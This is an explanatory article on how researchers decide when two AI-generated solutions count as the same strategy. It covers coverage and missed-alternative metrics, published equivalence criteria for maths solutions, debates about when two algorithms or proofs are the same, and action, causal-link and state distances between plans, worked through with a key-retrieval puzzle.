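# When two AI solutions count as the same strategy

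## What a missed alternative is, and why strategies must be counted first

Many problems have more than one correct solution. A student may be able to solve a geometry exercise with either coordinates or similar triangles, and a manager can usually assign a week's shifts in several ways. When researchers test an artificial intelligence (AI) system on such a problem, they normally check whether its answer is right. Some now also check which of the known ways to solve the problem the system produced. A known way that it left out is a missed alternative. Most of this research concerns language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which can attempt the same problem many times with different results.

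Psychologists observed the same phenomenon in people much earlier. In a classic experiment, participants used jugs of known volume to measure out a quantity of water. One simple procedure solved the first five problems, but the next, which looked similar, needed a different one. Many participants called this problem insoluble, although people who had not seen the first five solved it easily. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) describes this experiment and a later one in which chess experts looking for the fastest win found a familiar checkmate in five moves and overlooked a checkmate in three. Psychologists call this the Einstellung (mental set) effect: a familiar solution blocks the discovery of a better one. In Sheridan and Reingold's own study, 17 experts and 17 novices faced a position with a familiar good move and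 a better move elsewhere on the board. Eight players in each group chose the familiar move, even though the experts played much better over the whole test.

Such a miss is easy to identify in chess, because it is clear whether two moves are the same, and a mate in three is better than a mate in five. In most other problems, an alternative may be no better than the first solution, and someone has to decide whether it is a different solution or the first one with a detail changed.

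### The key under the grate

In a small household puzzle, a steel key on a ring has fallen through a grate and lies out of reach. There are six ways to get it back. Three involve lowering a string between the bars with a magnet, a hook or sticky tape on the end. Two involve unscrewing the grate, with a screwdriver or a coin, and reaching in. The last involves pushing a vacuum cleaner hose between the bars and lifting the key by suction.

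A *solution* is one complete, correct answer to a problem together with the way of reaching it, so the puzzle has six solutions even though all of them end with the same key in the same hand. A *strategy* is a group of solutions that count as the same way of solving the problem under a stated criterion. A *reference list* contains the known strategies for a problem, and evaluators compare a system's solutions with it. A *missed alternative* is a strategy on the list that the system did not produce under the test conditions. *Coverage* is the share of the list that the system's solutions match, and the *missed-alternative rate* is one minus coverage.

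Research on mathematics teaching had most of these concepts before they were needed for evaluating AI. Mahlaba (2020), in *The State of South African Mathematics Education*, reviews the work of Roza Leikin, who distinguishes the solutions that one person finds unaided (an individual solution space) from those that a group finds together and those that expert mathematicians produce (an expert solution space). An expert solution space is close to a reference list, and any solution in it that a pupil's own space lacks is effectively a missed alternative.

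Recent papers use *coverage* in more than one sense. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses it much as above. Its measure, cover@n, is the share of known human solution ideas that a model recovers in n attempts. For one contest problem, the human write-ups contained four ideas. In 32 attempts, a specially trained model found three of them and missed dynamic programming, which builds up an answer from the answers to smaller cases. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses *coverage* to mean the expected number of distinct approaches in a fixed number of correct solutions. This count shows how varied a system's output is, but identifying the missing strategies also requires a list to compare the solutions against.

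### Why accuracy does not show it

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so a solver can get full marks using only one method. A person who always fishes for the key with a magnet scores the same as a person who uses a different method each time, if both always succeed.

Repeating the test does not cure this if the evaluator still records only success. Let P be the chance that one attempt is correct. The chance of at least one correct answer in K attempts, known as pass@K, is

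1 − (1 − P)ᴷ

Now let q be the share of the correct attempts that go to one particular alternative. The expected number of different correct alternatives among the K attempts is the sum, over all alternatives, of

1 − (1 − P·q)ᴷ

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, set out both formulas, and only the second contains q. Suppose a problem has six valid answers and two systems are always right. One repeats a single answer and the other spreads its attempts evenly over all six. After six attempts pass@K is 1 for both, while the expected number of different answers is 1 for the first system and about 4 for the second. The count has a flaw of its own, because it rises with P: a system can find more alternatives merely by being right more often. For that reason d'Aliberti and colleagues prefer the chance that two correct responses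 to the same problem are different solutions, which leaves accuracy out.

They tested this on ModeBench, a collection of problems that each have many valid solutions. A program checks each response and identifies which solution it gives. Seven leading models answered 99.1% of the questions on the three easier levels correctly, but the chance that two of their correct responses differed averaged only 0.232. The most varied of the models with fewer than two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reached 0.570, though it answered just 27.3% of its prompts. One family of tasks asks for a colouring of a network in which linked points never share a colour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 128 of these problems eight times each. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but they produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Even 512 attempts per problem produced far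 fewer colourings than are known to exist. *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in competition mathematics, where some models got nearly every final answer right but their coverage of human strategies was much lower.

Training may be part of the explanation. Developers often reward a model for each answer that passes an automatic check, and a familiar solution earns the same reward as one the model has never produced. A solution that is slightly more common early on therefore earns more reward, which makes it more common still. D'Aliberti and colleagues derive this feedback from an idealised model of training, and their experiments fit it. In the programming task, the small model Qwen2.5-3B solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before such training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

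### Missed under which conditions

A system that misses an alternative may still be able to find it. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave four models logic puzzles with exactly two, four or six valid assignments. On the puzzles with six, the most frequent assignment made up 58–72% of a model's valid outputs, compared with about 26% expected if the model had chosen evenly. Hou and Tang then added clues that left only one target assignment valid. Success averaged 95–100%, even for assignments that the models had produced only 4–10% of the time when free to choose. Success was lower (77–100%) on a second set of puzzles, written in everyday language, but the models found the rarely chosen assignments about as reliably as the ones they had favoured. As Hou and Tang point out, extra clues also make a puzzle easier, so the result shows that the models could reach these assignments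 with help, but not whether they had considered them at the start.

The chess experimenters used the same method. When they altered the position so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, a control group of experts found the shorter one. In school algebra, *Measures of Potential Flexibility and Practical Flexibility in Equation Solving* distinguishes knowing several strategies from using them. Students in that study scored much higher on accuracy than on either kind of flexibility.

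The definition needs the phrase "under the test conditions" because a claim that a system missed the vacuum cleaner means little without the wording of the request, the number of attempts and any hints the system had. The request matters especially, since a model that gives one strategy when asked for one has done what was asked. Yang and colleagues put each problem to their models twice, once asking for a solution and once asking for multiple distinct strategies, and they measured coverage on the second request.

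### Six strategies, three, or some other number

The number of strategies in the key puzzle depends on what makes two solutions different. If every change of tool makes a new strategy, there are six. If strategies differ only by what holds the key on its way up, there are five, since both ways of unscrewing the grate end with a hand lifting the key. If they differ only by general method, there are three: using a string, opening the grate and using suction. If all that matters is whether the grate stays in place, there are two. Suppose a system proposes only the magnet on a string. If there are six strategies, it has missed the hook, the tape, the screwdriver, the coin and the vacuum cleaner. If there are three, it has missed opening the grate and using suction, but not the hook and the tape, which are versions of what it proposed.

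*Granularity* is the choice of how small a difference is enough to make two solutions different strategies. A fine grouping gives more strategies than a coarse one. Which grouping is right depends on its purpose, not on any fact about keys or grates. A shopkeeper who has run out of magnets needs the fine count, because it lists the hook as a separate option. An engineer who wants methods that don't all fail together will find the coarse count more useful, because the magnet and the hook both fail if the string is too short.

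Creativity researchers routinely count solutions separately from the categories they fall into. They ask people for as many solutions as possible to an open task, such as dividing a square into equal parts. *Mathematical Creativity in Adults* describes a scoring scheme in which fluency is the number of correct answers and flexibility is the number of categories those answers fall into. A person who offers the magnet, the hook and the tape has a fluency of three, but their flexibility score depends on categories that the scorer has to supply.

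Solutions are easier to tell apart when they differ in the answer itself than when they differ only in strategy. The University of Haifa's *Creativity in Mathematics and Task Types* distinguishes tasks that call for several strategies on a single problem from tasks that have several outcomes. ModeBench includes both. Its network-colouring tasks have several outcomes, while in its algebra problems two different series of steps can lead to the same result. A program can compare outcomes consistently and with little computation, but someone has to write the rule it applies. That rule could count two colourings that differ only by swapping red and blue throughout as either one solution or two.

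The judgement is harder to hide with strategies. In one of the contest problems that Yang and colleagues used, a child has two red, three blue and four green cubes, and the solver must find how many different towers of eight cubes the child can build, with one cube left over. Their reference list has two strategies. The first is to count the arrangements of all nine cubes, 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260, since each tower of eight determines the ninth cube and so corresponds to exactly one arrangement. The second is to count the towers separately for a spare red, blue or green cube, and add 280, 420 and 560. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, used neither exactly. It started with all 6,561 ways of colouring eight positions in three colours and subtracted those with too many cubes of some colour. The coders classified this as the second strategy. That is defensible, but a stricter coder could have called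 it a third strategy, and every model that did not use it would then have missed an alternative that is not on the actual list.

### The order of the work

A count of missed alternatives therefore comes last, after five steps that settle what there is to miss.

1. Choose a criterion, which states the differences that make two solutions different strategies. In the key puzzle it has to settle whether the object on the end of the string matters.
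2. Compare the solutions with one another under that criterion, by measuring how far apart they are or by judging them directly.
3. Group the solutions that are close enough to count as one strategy.
4. Check the groups against the judgement of people who understand the problem.
5. List the known strategies. The list may come from human solutions, from earlier results or, when the problem is small enough, from a complete search.
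6. Compute the share of the list that the system's solutions do not match.

The same criterion has to apply to the list and to the system's output. If the hook and the magnet are separate strategies on the list, but the person matching the output does not distinguish them, a proposal to use "something on a string" could count as one strategy or as three.

In practice, the steps are not always done in order. Yang and colleagues had already grouped the human solutions when the models' output revealed further distinctions, and some equivalences, that the coders had not considered. In a few cases, they changed the groups. This probably improved the list, but it also meant that the models being tested had influenced the list used to evaluate them.

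## Deciding which differences make a different strategy

Two groups of researchers can use different criteria for the same problem without either being wrong, because they may be counting strategies for different purposes.

The coloured-cube problem shows how much the purpose of the comparison matters. One solution arranges all nine cubes, and another adds up three cases, one for each colour of spare cube. GPT-5.4 used inclusion–exclusion, subtracting the forbidden colourings from the total and adding back those it had subtracted twice.

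### What the count is for

Yang and colleagues give teaching as one reason for studying strategies. An AI tutor can guide a pupil step by step only if its guidance fits the method the pupil is already using. A pupil who has begun to subtract the forbidden colourings gets little help from an explanation of the three cases, so a teacher has reason to treat the two methods as different strategies.

Someone who wants to guard against errors needs a second method that won't repeat the mistakes of the first. Inclusion–exclusion is a good check on the three cases because the two calculations share no intermediate numbers. But it wouldn't catch a misreading of the problem, such as treating two red cubes as distinguishable, because both calculations would start from the same misreading.

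A fine criterion, which counts slightly different solutions as separate strategies, suits a search for overlooked options. Listing two near-duplicates wastes a little of the reader's time, but merging them may hide the only option available.

A coarse criterion suits training better. *Rewarding the Rare* gives a correct attempt more influence on the model if few other attempts at the same problem use its strategy. It multiplies the learning signal from each attempt by 1/fᵅ, where f is the number of attempts counted as using the same strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. Suppose α is 1, five attempts use the three cases and one uses inclusion–exclusion. The inclusion–exclusion attempt keeps its full weight if these count as two strategies, but only a sixth of it if they count as one. Under a very fine criterion, an old method in new notation would also keep its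 full weight, and the model could learn to vary only its notation.

### Four written criteria

Yang and colleagues define a strategy as a family of solutions that share "a decisive reasoning move that determines the structural form of the argument". The move may come at the start of a solution or near the end. Differences in algebraic manipulation, order of calculation or style of explanation do not count. Their request for multiple strategies included a version of this definition, so the models had been told which differences mattered. Their coders defined the strategies separately for each problem, so "casework" may not mean the same thing in two different problems.

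Lee and colleagues say that two correct solutions follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the set-up, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as coordinates or the classical geometry of points and lines.

Since a difference in any one of the three respects is enough, this definition separates solutions fairly finely. In early trials, the language model that Lee and colleagues used for grouping separated solutions that differed only in notation, formatting or a final check. So they instructed it to merge solutions whenever the distinction was unclear, and usually to merge two solutions if the same sentence could explain why both worked. The people who labelled pairs of solutions for comparison received the three respects but not the rule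 about merging, so their criteria differed slightly from the model's.

*Rewarding the Rare* instructs the model that groups solutions to separate them "only when their overarching strategies are completely distinct". Differences in sub-steps or implementation do not count, and in physics neither does the choice of coordinates. The paper's own example sets a low bar, counting solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by factoring as different from using the quadratic formula, even though the instruction sounds like the most demanding of the four criteria. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, are interested in larger differences than the kind of flexibility found in equation solving. The model must also write its own classification criteria before it groups the solutions, so part of the criterion is new for every problem.

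The criteria in *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2024) are older and broader. The researchers showed large language models (LLMs) some known solutions to a problem and asked for a different one. After consulting several mathematicians, they listed five differences, any of which could make a solution distinct. A solution could use a fundamentally different method, take significantly different intermediate steps, rest on different assumptions, apply to a wider class of problems, or be much simpler or more complex.

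The three criteria of 2026 leave out complexity and give no weight to intermediate steps as such. Complexity is left out for a good reason, because a solver could otherwise turn an old solution into a new one by making it needlessly long. The 2024 task is still in use. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) include it among the eight tests of creativity in *CreativityPrism*, and they accept that diversity is defined differently in different domains.

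### The cube towers under each criterion

In a note on the three cases, Yang and colleagues told their coders to treat generating functions and case-based complementary counting (counting what is forbidden and subtracting it) as equivalent to them. Inclusion–exclusion is a form of complementary counting, which explains why the coders gave it the same label as the three cases.

A generating function is a product of polynomials that keeps track of a count. Here it has one factor for each colour, and the power of x shows how many cubes of that colour are in the tower:

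(1 + x + x²/2!) · (1 + x + x²/2! + x³/3!) · (1 + x + x²/2! + x³/3! + x⁴/4!)

The number of towers is 8! times the coefficient of x⁸. Exactly three combinations of terms produce x⁸, one for each colour of spare cube, and multiplying their coefficients by 8! gives 280, 420 and 560. These are the same three cases in another notation, so the note is right about generating functions. It is less obviously right about inclusion–exclusion, where none of those three numbers appears.

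The table shows how each criterion applies to the four methods. Only the row for Yang and colleagues reflects coders' decisions. The other rows are interpretations of the wording, which another reader could dispute.

| Criterion | Number of strategies | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding the Rare* | 1 or 2 | all together, or the nine-cube argument apart from the rest |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | nine-cube argument; the other three methods |
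| Lee and colleagues | probably 3 | nine-cube argument; three cases with generating function; inclusion–exclusion |
| Ye and colleagues | probably 4 | each method separate |

Under the criterion of Lee and colleagues, inclusion–exclusion is probably a separate strategy because its set-up is different. The solver starts with every colouring, including impossible ones, and needs a different sentence to explain why the method works. The generating function counts as the same strategy as the three cases because it is an equivalent reformulation of them. Under the 2024 criteria, the extra complexity of inclusion–exclusion is enough to make it a separate strategy.

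Those older criteria also show that the methods differ in generality. The nine-cube argument works only because exactly one cube is left over. With two left over, a tower of seven would match one arrangement of nine cubes if the spare cubes had the same colour and two arrangements if they had different colours. The other three methods would still work in that case.

*Rewarding the Rare* has a "completely distinct" rule under which all four methods could count as a single strategy. But its comparison of model and human solutions gives generating functions as an example of a high-level strategy, which suggests a different answer.

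A system that offers the nine-cube argument and the three cases has therefore found every strategy on Yang and colleagues' list, but it has missed one of three under Lee and colleagues' criterion and two of four under the 2024 criteria.

The same criterion can also be finer on some problems than on others. In another problem from Yang and colleagues, a walker steps left or right on each coin toss, and the solver must find the probability of reaching 4 within eight tosses. The coders separated solutions that split the possibilities by the number of heads from solutions that split them by when the walker first reaches 4, although both are casework. A third problem asks for the smallest m for which m⁴ + 1 is divisible by 17². The list separates expanding (a + 17k)⁴ directly from using Hensel's lemma, a theorem whose proof rests on the same kind of expansion. Coders who merged inclusion–exclusion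 with the three cases could have merged these too. These decisions don't contradict each other, because the strategies are specific to each problem, but a total over many problems adds together broad and narrow strategies.

The criteria are harder to apply outside mathematics. In the key puzzle, there could be three strategies if solutions are grouped by their decisive move, which is lowering something on a string, opening the grate or using suction. "Completely distinct" might leave two, one that opens the grate and one that leaves it in place. Under the 2024 criteria there could be five, because a hook has to catch the ring and tape has to be pressed against the key, which makes them different strategies. A screwdriver and a coin would count as one, since they do the same job in the same steps. If "tools" meant physical tools, there would be six. Lee and colleagues expect that fields such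 as programming and open-ended planning may need their own definitions.

### Whether one criterion is correct

If one criterion were correct regardless of purpose, the others would be approximations to it. Computer scientists have looked for such a criterion for algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs carry out. It can't require identical programs, because renaming a variable would then create a new algorithm, and it can't require only identical results, because every correct way of sorting a list would then be the same algorithm. Shipman (2020) also rejects the results criterion in a mailing-list discussion, *PhD position in proof theory at the University of Bath*, arguing that essentially different algorithms can compute the same function and that proving they do may be harder than writing either of them.

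Noson Yanofsky looks for a middle position in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2011). He defines an algorithm as the class of all programs that express it. For a restricted family of programs, he lists the rewritings that leave a program essentially the same. Two programs belong to the same algorithm if a series of these rewritings turns one into the other.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no suitable division into classes exists. Such a division requires sameness to be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Ordinary judgements about algorithms do not seem to be transitive, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

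The cube towers provide a chain of this kind. The three cases and the generating function are the same calculation in different notation. Each factor of the generating function can also be written as the endless series eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2! + …, minus the terms that stand for too many cubes of that colour. Multiplying out the product in this form, and taking 8! times the coefficient of x⁸, gives

6,561 − 3,489 − 1,697 − 577 + 406 + 56 = 1,260

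These are the numbers in the inclusion–exclusion solution. Each step looks like a change of notation, yet many people would call the first and last solutions different methods.

A defender of Yanofsky could accept the result and count the three cases and inclusion–exclusion as one method. But if every algebraic rewriting leaves the strategy unchanged, all four methods are one strategy. Over a common denominator, the three cases add up to 8!·(2 + 3 + 4)/(2!·3!·4!), which is 9!/(2!·3!·4!), the formula from the nine-cube argument. Someone has to decide which rewritings to allow, and Yanofsky's definition records such a decision without showing that it is right for every use.

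The objection counts against the everyday notion of "the same algorithm", but people can still define a precise relation for a particular purpose. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) treats two algorithms as equivalent if they have the same states and vocabulary and behave the same way in all possible situations. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) compares the traces programs leave as they run, so two differently written programs can express the same algorithm.

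Another option is to measure how different two solutions are, rather than ask whether they are the same. *When are two algorithms the same? Towards addressing Hilbert's 24th problem* (2025) uses a metric, a measure of distance. A metric can handle chains of small changes, since many short distances can add up to a long one. But someone still has to decide how much each kind of change adds to the distance, and counting strategies also requires a threshold.

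### Proofs and similarity in general

The mathematician Timothy Gowers asked the same question about proofs in a 2007 blog post, *When are two proofs essentially the same?* Mathematicians can often tell a minor variant from a new proof, but they have no accepted formal test that reproduces these judgements. Straßburger's *What is a logic, and what is a proof?* contrasts proofs with groups, a type of algebraic structure. In group theory, two groups are the same if they are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the elements of one produces the other.

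*Only one proof*, a mailing-list post, doubts that proofs can be reliably classified by their main idea, a criterion close to looking for a decisive reasoning move. Its example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Two teams proved it by finding a set of configurations such that every map contains at least one of them and each can be reduced to a simpler one. The post answers "Yes and no" when asking whether the two proofs are essentially the same, with the "yes" resting on this shared crucial idea. It adds that such differences appear less significant to people with more powerful intellects. This is a problem for a criterion meant to serve teaching, because a move that is decisive for a pupil may be routine for the expert who codes the solutions.

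Experts with different aims can disagree about whether two proofs are the same, even when they know the same facts. *This proof which is not one* (2025) describes a long dispute about ancient Greek geometric proofs rewritten in modern algebra. Mathematicians tend to regard the rewritten proof as essentially the same, while historians tend to regard it as different. The notation hardly matters to someone checking whether the theorem holds, but it matters a great deal to someone studying how the Greeks reasoned.

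The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more general argument in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). Any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them similar is uninformative until someone specifies the respect. Counting shared properties doesn't show which things are more alike, because if every possible group of objects corresponds to a property, every pair of objects shares equally many. Of the possible groups of the six solutions to the key puzzle, 16 contain both the magnet and the hook, and 16 contain both the magnet and the vacuum cleaner. The magnet is more similar to the hook than to the vacuum cleaner only if some properties matter more than others, and Goodman held that their importance varies with the situation. At an airport, a pilot compares pieces of luggage by weight, while a passenger compares them by owner and destination.

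The counting argument is weaker than it seems because most of those groups are arbitrary. "Hangs on a string" describes a real feature that explains why three of the solutions fail when the string is too short. But the puzzle has several real features, and they group the solutions differently. The magnet hangs on a string like the hook, but it has the same advantage as the vacuum cleaner, which is that it doesn't have to catch the ring. Facts about the solutions can therefore narrow down the reasonable criteria, but not to a single one.

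### Why a stated purpose is enough

Measurement does not require a criterion that is correct for every purpose. The number of occupations in a town depends on how statisticians classify jobs, but they can still compare two towns by using one classification for both. Researchers can likewise compare how many alternatives AI systems miss, provided they fix the criterion in advance and apply it equally to the reference list and to every system.

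Knowing the purpose also lets us test a criterion and find out if it is a bad one. Lee and colleagues tested whether using a range of approaches helps when a system generates several solutions and then selects an answer, for instance by majority vote. They compared sets of solutions that covered fewer or more approaches, keeping the size of the sets and the expected quality of a single solution the same. Sets that covered more approaches did better for all three models tested. There would have been little reason to expect this if the grouping had captured only differences in wording. The test used only problems with at least three workable approaches, and it supports the criterion for this use, not for teaching.

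Chains remain a problem even when the comparison has a purpose. Evaluators can limit the problem by comparing each solution with fixed entries on a reference list, so they never follow a chain from one solution to the next. A solution about midway between two entries may still match both, and Yang and colleagues allowed the label "uncertain" for such cases.

Starting from the same human solutions does not make results comparable across criteria. Yang and colleagues took their human solutions from the website Art of Problem Solving and merged them into families. Ye and colleagues took theirs from the same site but used the individual solutions as references. A solution that is new under Ye and colleagues' 2024 criteria can therefore be a version of a known strategy on Yang and colleagues' 2026 list.

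## Comparing plans by their actions, causal links and states

The difference between two solutions is easiest to measure when both use the same fixed vocabulary. Automated planning, a branch of AI, provides one. A program called a planner receives a description of a situation, a goal and the available actions, and searches for a sequence of actions, called a *plan*, that leads to the goal. A second program can compare two plans by matching names alone. People still decide which differences matter when they choose what to compare and how to describe the task.

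### What a planning task contains

*Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) defines a planning task by its facts, actions, starting state and goal. A fact is a statement that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the string is in hand". A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, the facts it changes.

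*From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) expresses the effects as a function γ. If s is a state and a is an action, γ(s, a) is the state that follows. A plan with the actions a₁, a₂, …, aₘ is valid if the state

γ(…γ(γ(I, a₁), a₂)…, aₘ)

satisfies the goal, where I is the starting state. In other words, performing the actions in order from the start has to achieve the goal.

In the key puzzle the goal is to have the key in hand, and the six solutions become six plans.

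| Solution | Plan |
|---|---|
| Magnet, hook or tape | take string; take X; fix X to string; lower string; raise string |
| Screwdriver or coin | take X; unscrew grate with X; lift grate; reach in |
| Vacuum cleaner | take vacuum cleaner; take hose; fit hose; suck up key |

X stands for the tool, so "take magnet" and "take hook" are different actions, whereas "lower string" is the same action whatever is on the end. Each action makes one new fact true and none false. In the magnet plan these facts are, in order, string in hand, magnet in hand, line armed, line down and key in hand. "Line armed" means the string has something on it that can lift the key, so it is the same fact for the magnet, the hook and the tape. Lowering the string requires only that the line be armed. In the screwdriver plan the facts are, in order, screwdriver in hand, grate loose, grate open and key in hand.

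This description is simplified. A fuller one would record that the line is no longer down once someone has raised it, and would include what is true at the start, such as the magnet lying in a drawer. These details would change the numbers below, but not how to calculate them.

### Three distances

*Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans* (Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues, 2007) introduced the three distances to help planners produce several different plans for one goal. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for similar plans or relied on an expert's description of one subject area. Srivastava's group wanted measures that would work in any area. One reason for wanting different plans, similar to the engineer's concern in the key puzzle, was that if one combination of web services fails, its replacement should be unlikely to fail at the same time. Another was computer security,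 where an analyst wants to know the different ways an intruder could attack.

*Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2012) set out the formulas in full and gave another reason to generate diverse plans. A planner often has no information about what its user prefers, and offering different plans makes it more likely that one is close to what the user wants. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) counts the 2007 proposal among the first for generating diverse plans in any domain, and *Behaviour Planning* (2024) cites both the 2007 and 2012 papers for measuring variety by distance.

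Each distance ranges from 0, when the two plans are identical in the respect it measures, to 1, when they have nothing in common in that respect.

The *action-set distance* treats a plan as an unordered set of actions. If A(p) is the set of actions in plan p and A(q) the set in plan q, the distance is

1 − |A(p) ∩ A(q)| / |A(p) ∪ A(q)|

The top of the fraction counts the actions that both plans use, and the bottom counts the actions that at least one of them uses. An evaluator can calculate this from the two lists of actions without knowing what any action does. The drawback is that order, repetition and purpose don't affect the result. Kulkarni and colleagues give a driving example in which order matters to people. Other drivers expect a car to signal before it moves into the next lane, not after. A plan that signals first and a plan that signals afterwards contain the same actions, so their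 action-set distance is 0.

The *causal-link distance* takes account of what each action is for. A causal link records that one action makes a fact true and that a later action needs this fact. In the magnet plan, one of the links is

fix magnet to string → line armed → lower string

The goal counts as the last user of facts, so "raise string → key in hand → goal" is a link too. The formula is the same as before, with the sets of links C(p) and C(q) in place of the sets of actions:

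1 − |C(p) ∩ C(q)| / |C(p) ∪ C(q)|

According to *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, planners have used causal links since the early 1990s to find and check plans that fix the order of only some of their actions. Two plans with the same actions and causal links have a causal-link distance of 0, even if the order of the actions differs. But someone has to supply the preconditions and effects of every action, and a plan may have more than one valid set of links. If two earlier actions both make a fact true, either could count as its source. Nguyen and colleagues used the source that their planner had recorded during its search.

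The *state-sequence distance* sets the actions aside and compares the situations they produce. The difference between two states s and t is

Δ(s, t) = 1 − |s ∩ t| / |s ∪ t|

The calculation pairs the states that follow the first action of each plan, then the states that follow the second, and so on, and takes the average. Suppose one plan has k steps, with states s₁ to sₖ, and the other has m steps, with states t₁ to tₘ, where m is no larger than k. The distance is

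(1/k) · [Δ(s₁, t₁) + … + Δ(sₘ, tₘ) + (k − m)]

Here each unmatched step of the longer plan counts as a complete difference. A second version in the 2012 paper assumes that the shorter plan's final state continues, and compares the leftover steps with that state. In the paper's example, two plans with no action in common are 13/18 (0.72) apart under the first version and 0.5 apart under the second.

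This distance compares only states, so it can be used on plans in different forms, such as a fixed list of actions and a policy (a rule that chooses each action according to the situation). It requires a simulator to work out the states. It also depends on timing, so it can count two plans as different when they differ only in the order of independent actions.

Srivastava and colleagues show how the three distances can disagree, using a task with three goals. The first plan achieves all three goals with three simultaneous actions. The second performs the same actions one after another. The third achieves the goals in the same order as the second, but uses different actions for two of them. The first two plans are identical when compared by action sets or causal links, and the third is different. When compared by states, the last two are identical and the first is different because it has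 no intermediate states. If any distance above 0 made a new strategy, each measure would give two strategies, but the state distance would group the plans differently from the other two.

### The key puzzle measured

The magnet and hook plans have five actions each and share three of them (taking, lowering and raising the string). Four of the seven different actions belong to only one plan, so the action-set distance is 4/7, or 0.57. Each plan has five causal links, but they share only two, from lowering to raising and from raising to the goal. Six of the eight different links belong to only one plan, so the causal-link distance is 6/8, or 0.75.

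The state-sequence distance between the two plans is 0.38, the average difference between their states over the five steps. Both plans begin by taking the string, so their first states are identical. After the second action, each state contains two facts, one of them shared, so the difference is 2/3. It then falls to 1/2, 2/5 and 1/3 as the plans add the same facts.

The screwdriver and coin plans share two of six actions and two of six causal links, so their action distance and causal-link distance are both 0.67. The distance between their states is 1 after the first action, then 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, for an average of 0.64.

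| Pair of plans | Action-set distance | Causal-link distance | State-sequence distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet and hook | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Screwdriver and coin | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Magnet plan and the same plan with its first two actions swapped | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Screwdriver and vacuum cleaner | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Magnet and screwdriver | 1 | 1 | 1 or 0.98 |

The last entry has two values because the plans differ in length and the two versions of the formula treat the leftover step differently. A string plan is just as far from the vacuum plan, so any two plans from different families are at least 0.96 apart on all three distances. They share only the fact that the key is in hand at the end. The distances clearly separate the three general methods, although the task description never mentions methods.

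Within the families, the action-set and causal-link distances rank the pairs differently. The magnet and hook plans are closer than the screwdriver and coin plans by actions (0.57 against 0.67) but further apart by causal links (0.75 against 0.67). The cause is the step that fixes the tool to the string. Changing the tool changes two actions in either family. Those actions affect two of the four links in a grate plan but three of the five in a string plan, because fixing requires both the tool and the string. The third link is the one from taking the string. Both string plans include that action, so the action-set distance counts it as shared, but its causal link differs because the string is for attaching a magnet in one plan and a hook in the other.

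The disagreement also depends on a small choice in how the actions are described. Suppose lowering the string required having it in hand as well as an armed line. Both plans would then gain the same link, from taking the string to lowering it. Six of nine links would be unshared instead of six of eight, so the causal-link distance would fall to 0.67 and the two pairs would tie.

The order of actions affects only the last column, the state-sequence distance. If someone takes the magnet before the string, the first state contains the magnet instead of the string. This is a complete difference at one of five steps, so the distance is 0.20, though few people would call it another way to retrieve the key. Order can also distort a comparison between tools. If the hook plan began with the hook and the magnet plan still began with the string, the distance between them would be 0.58 instead of 0.38.

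### What the experiments found

To compare the distances in practice, Srivastava's group used a planner to find k plans for one problem, with every two plans at least a distance d apart. The planner, GP-CSP, turns a planning task into a constraint problem, in which a solver looks for values that satisfy a list of rules. The researchers added the required distance as one more rule. They tried searching for all k plans at once, and also finding them one at a time, with each new plan far enough from the earlier ones. The second method solved many more cases, and the results below come from it. The test used six problems from a standard logistics collection, with values of d from 0.01 to 0.95.

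For comparison, the researchers also ran the solver with random choices and no distance rule. On the hardest problem, random search averaged more than 6,100 seconds per plan, while search with a distance rule averaged between 179 and 232 seconds, depending on the distance. The rule also produced more varied sets of plans, by average factors of 4.25 for actions, 7.31 for states and 2.79 for causal links. These factors somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because they compare the largest distance it could enforce with an average over the random sets.

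Plans with different actions were the hardest to find. GP-CSP solved 237 combinations of d and k when the rule used action sets, 462 when it used states and 565 when it used causal links. On one problem, with d at 0.5, it found at most two plans that differed enough in their actions, four in their states and five in their causal links. Srivastava and colleagues explain that plans with different actions will probably also have different states and causal links. But plans can differ in their states or links without differing much in their actions. The swapped magnet plan is an extreme case, with new states but no new action.

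Causal links lost their advantage on the harder problems, where the planner often found more plans that differed in their states. The researchers suspect that longer plans contain more dependencies, which leave less room to rearrange the actions. Action sets did have one advantage, which was speed. The planner was fastest with them in 84 of the 216 combinations it solved under all three distances, compared with 70 for states and 62 for causal links.

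The experimenters then took the sets made for one distance and measured them with the other two. The table gives the result as a multiple of the distance the planner enforced.

| Set made for | Measured by actions | Measured by causal links | Measured by states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-set distance | 1 | 1.985 | 1.262 |
| Causal-link distance | 0.461 | 1 | 0.938 |
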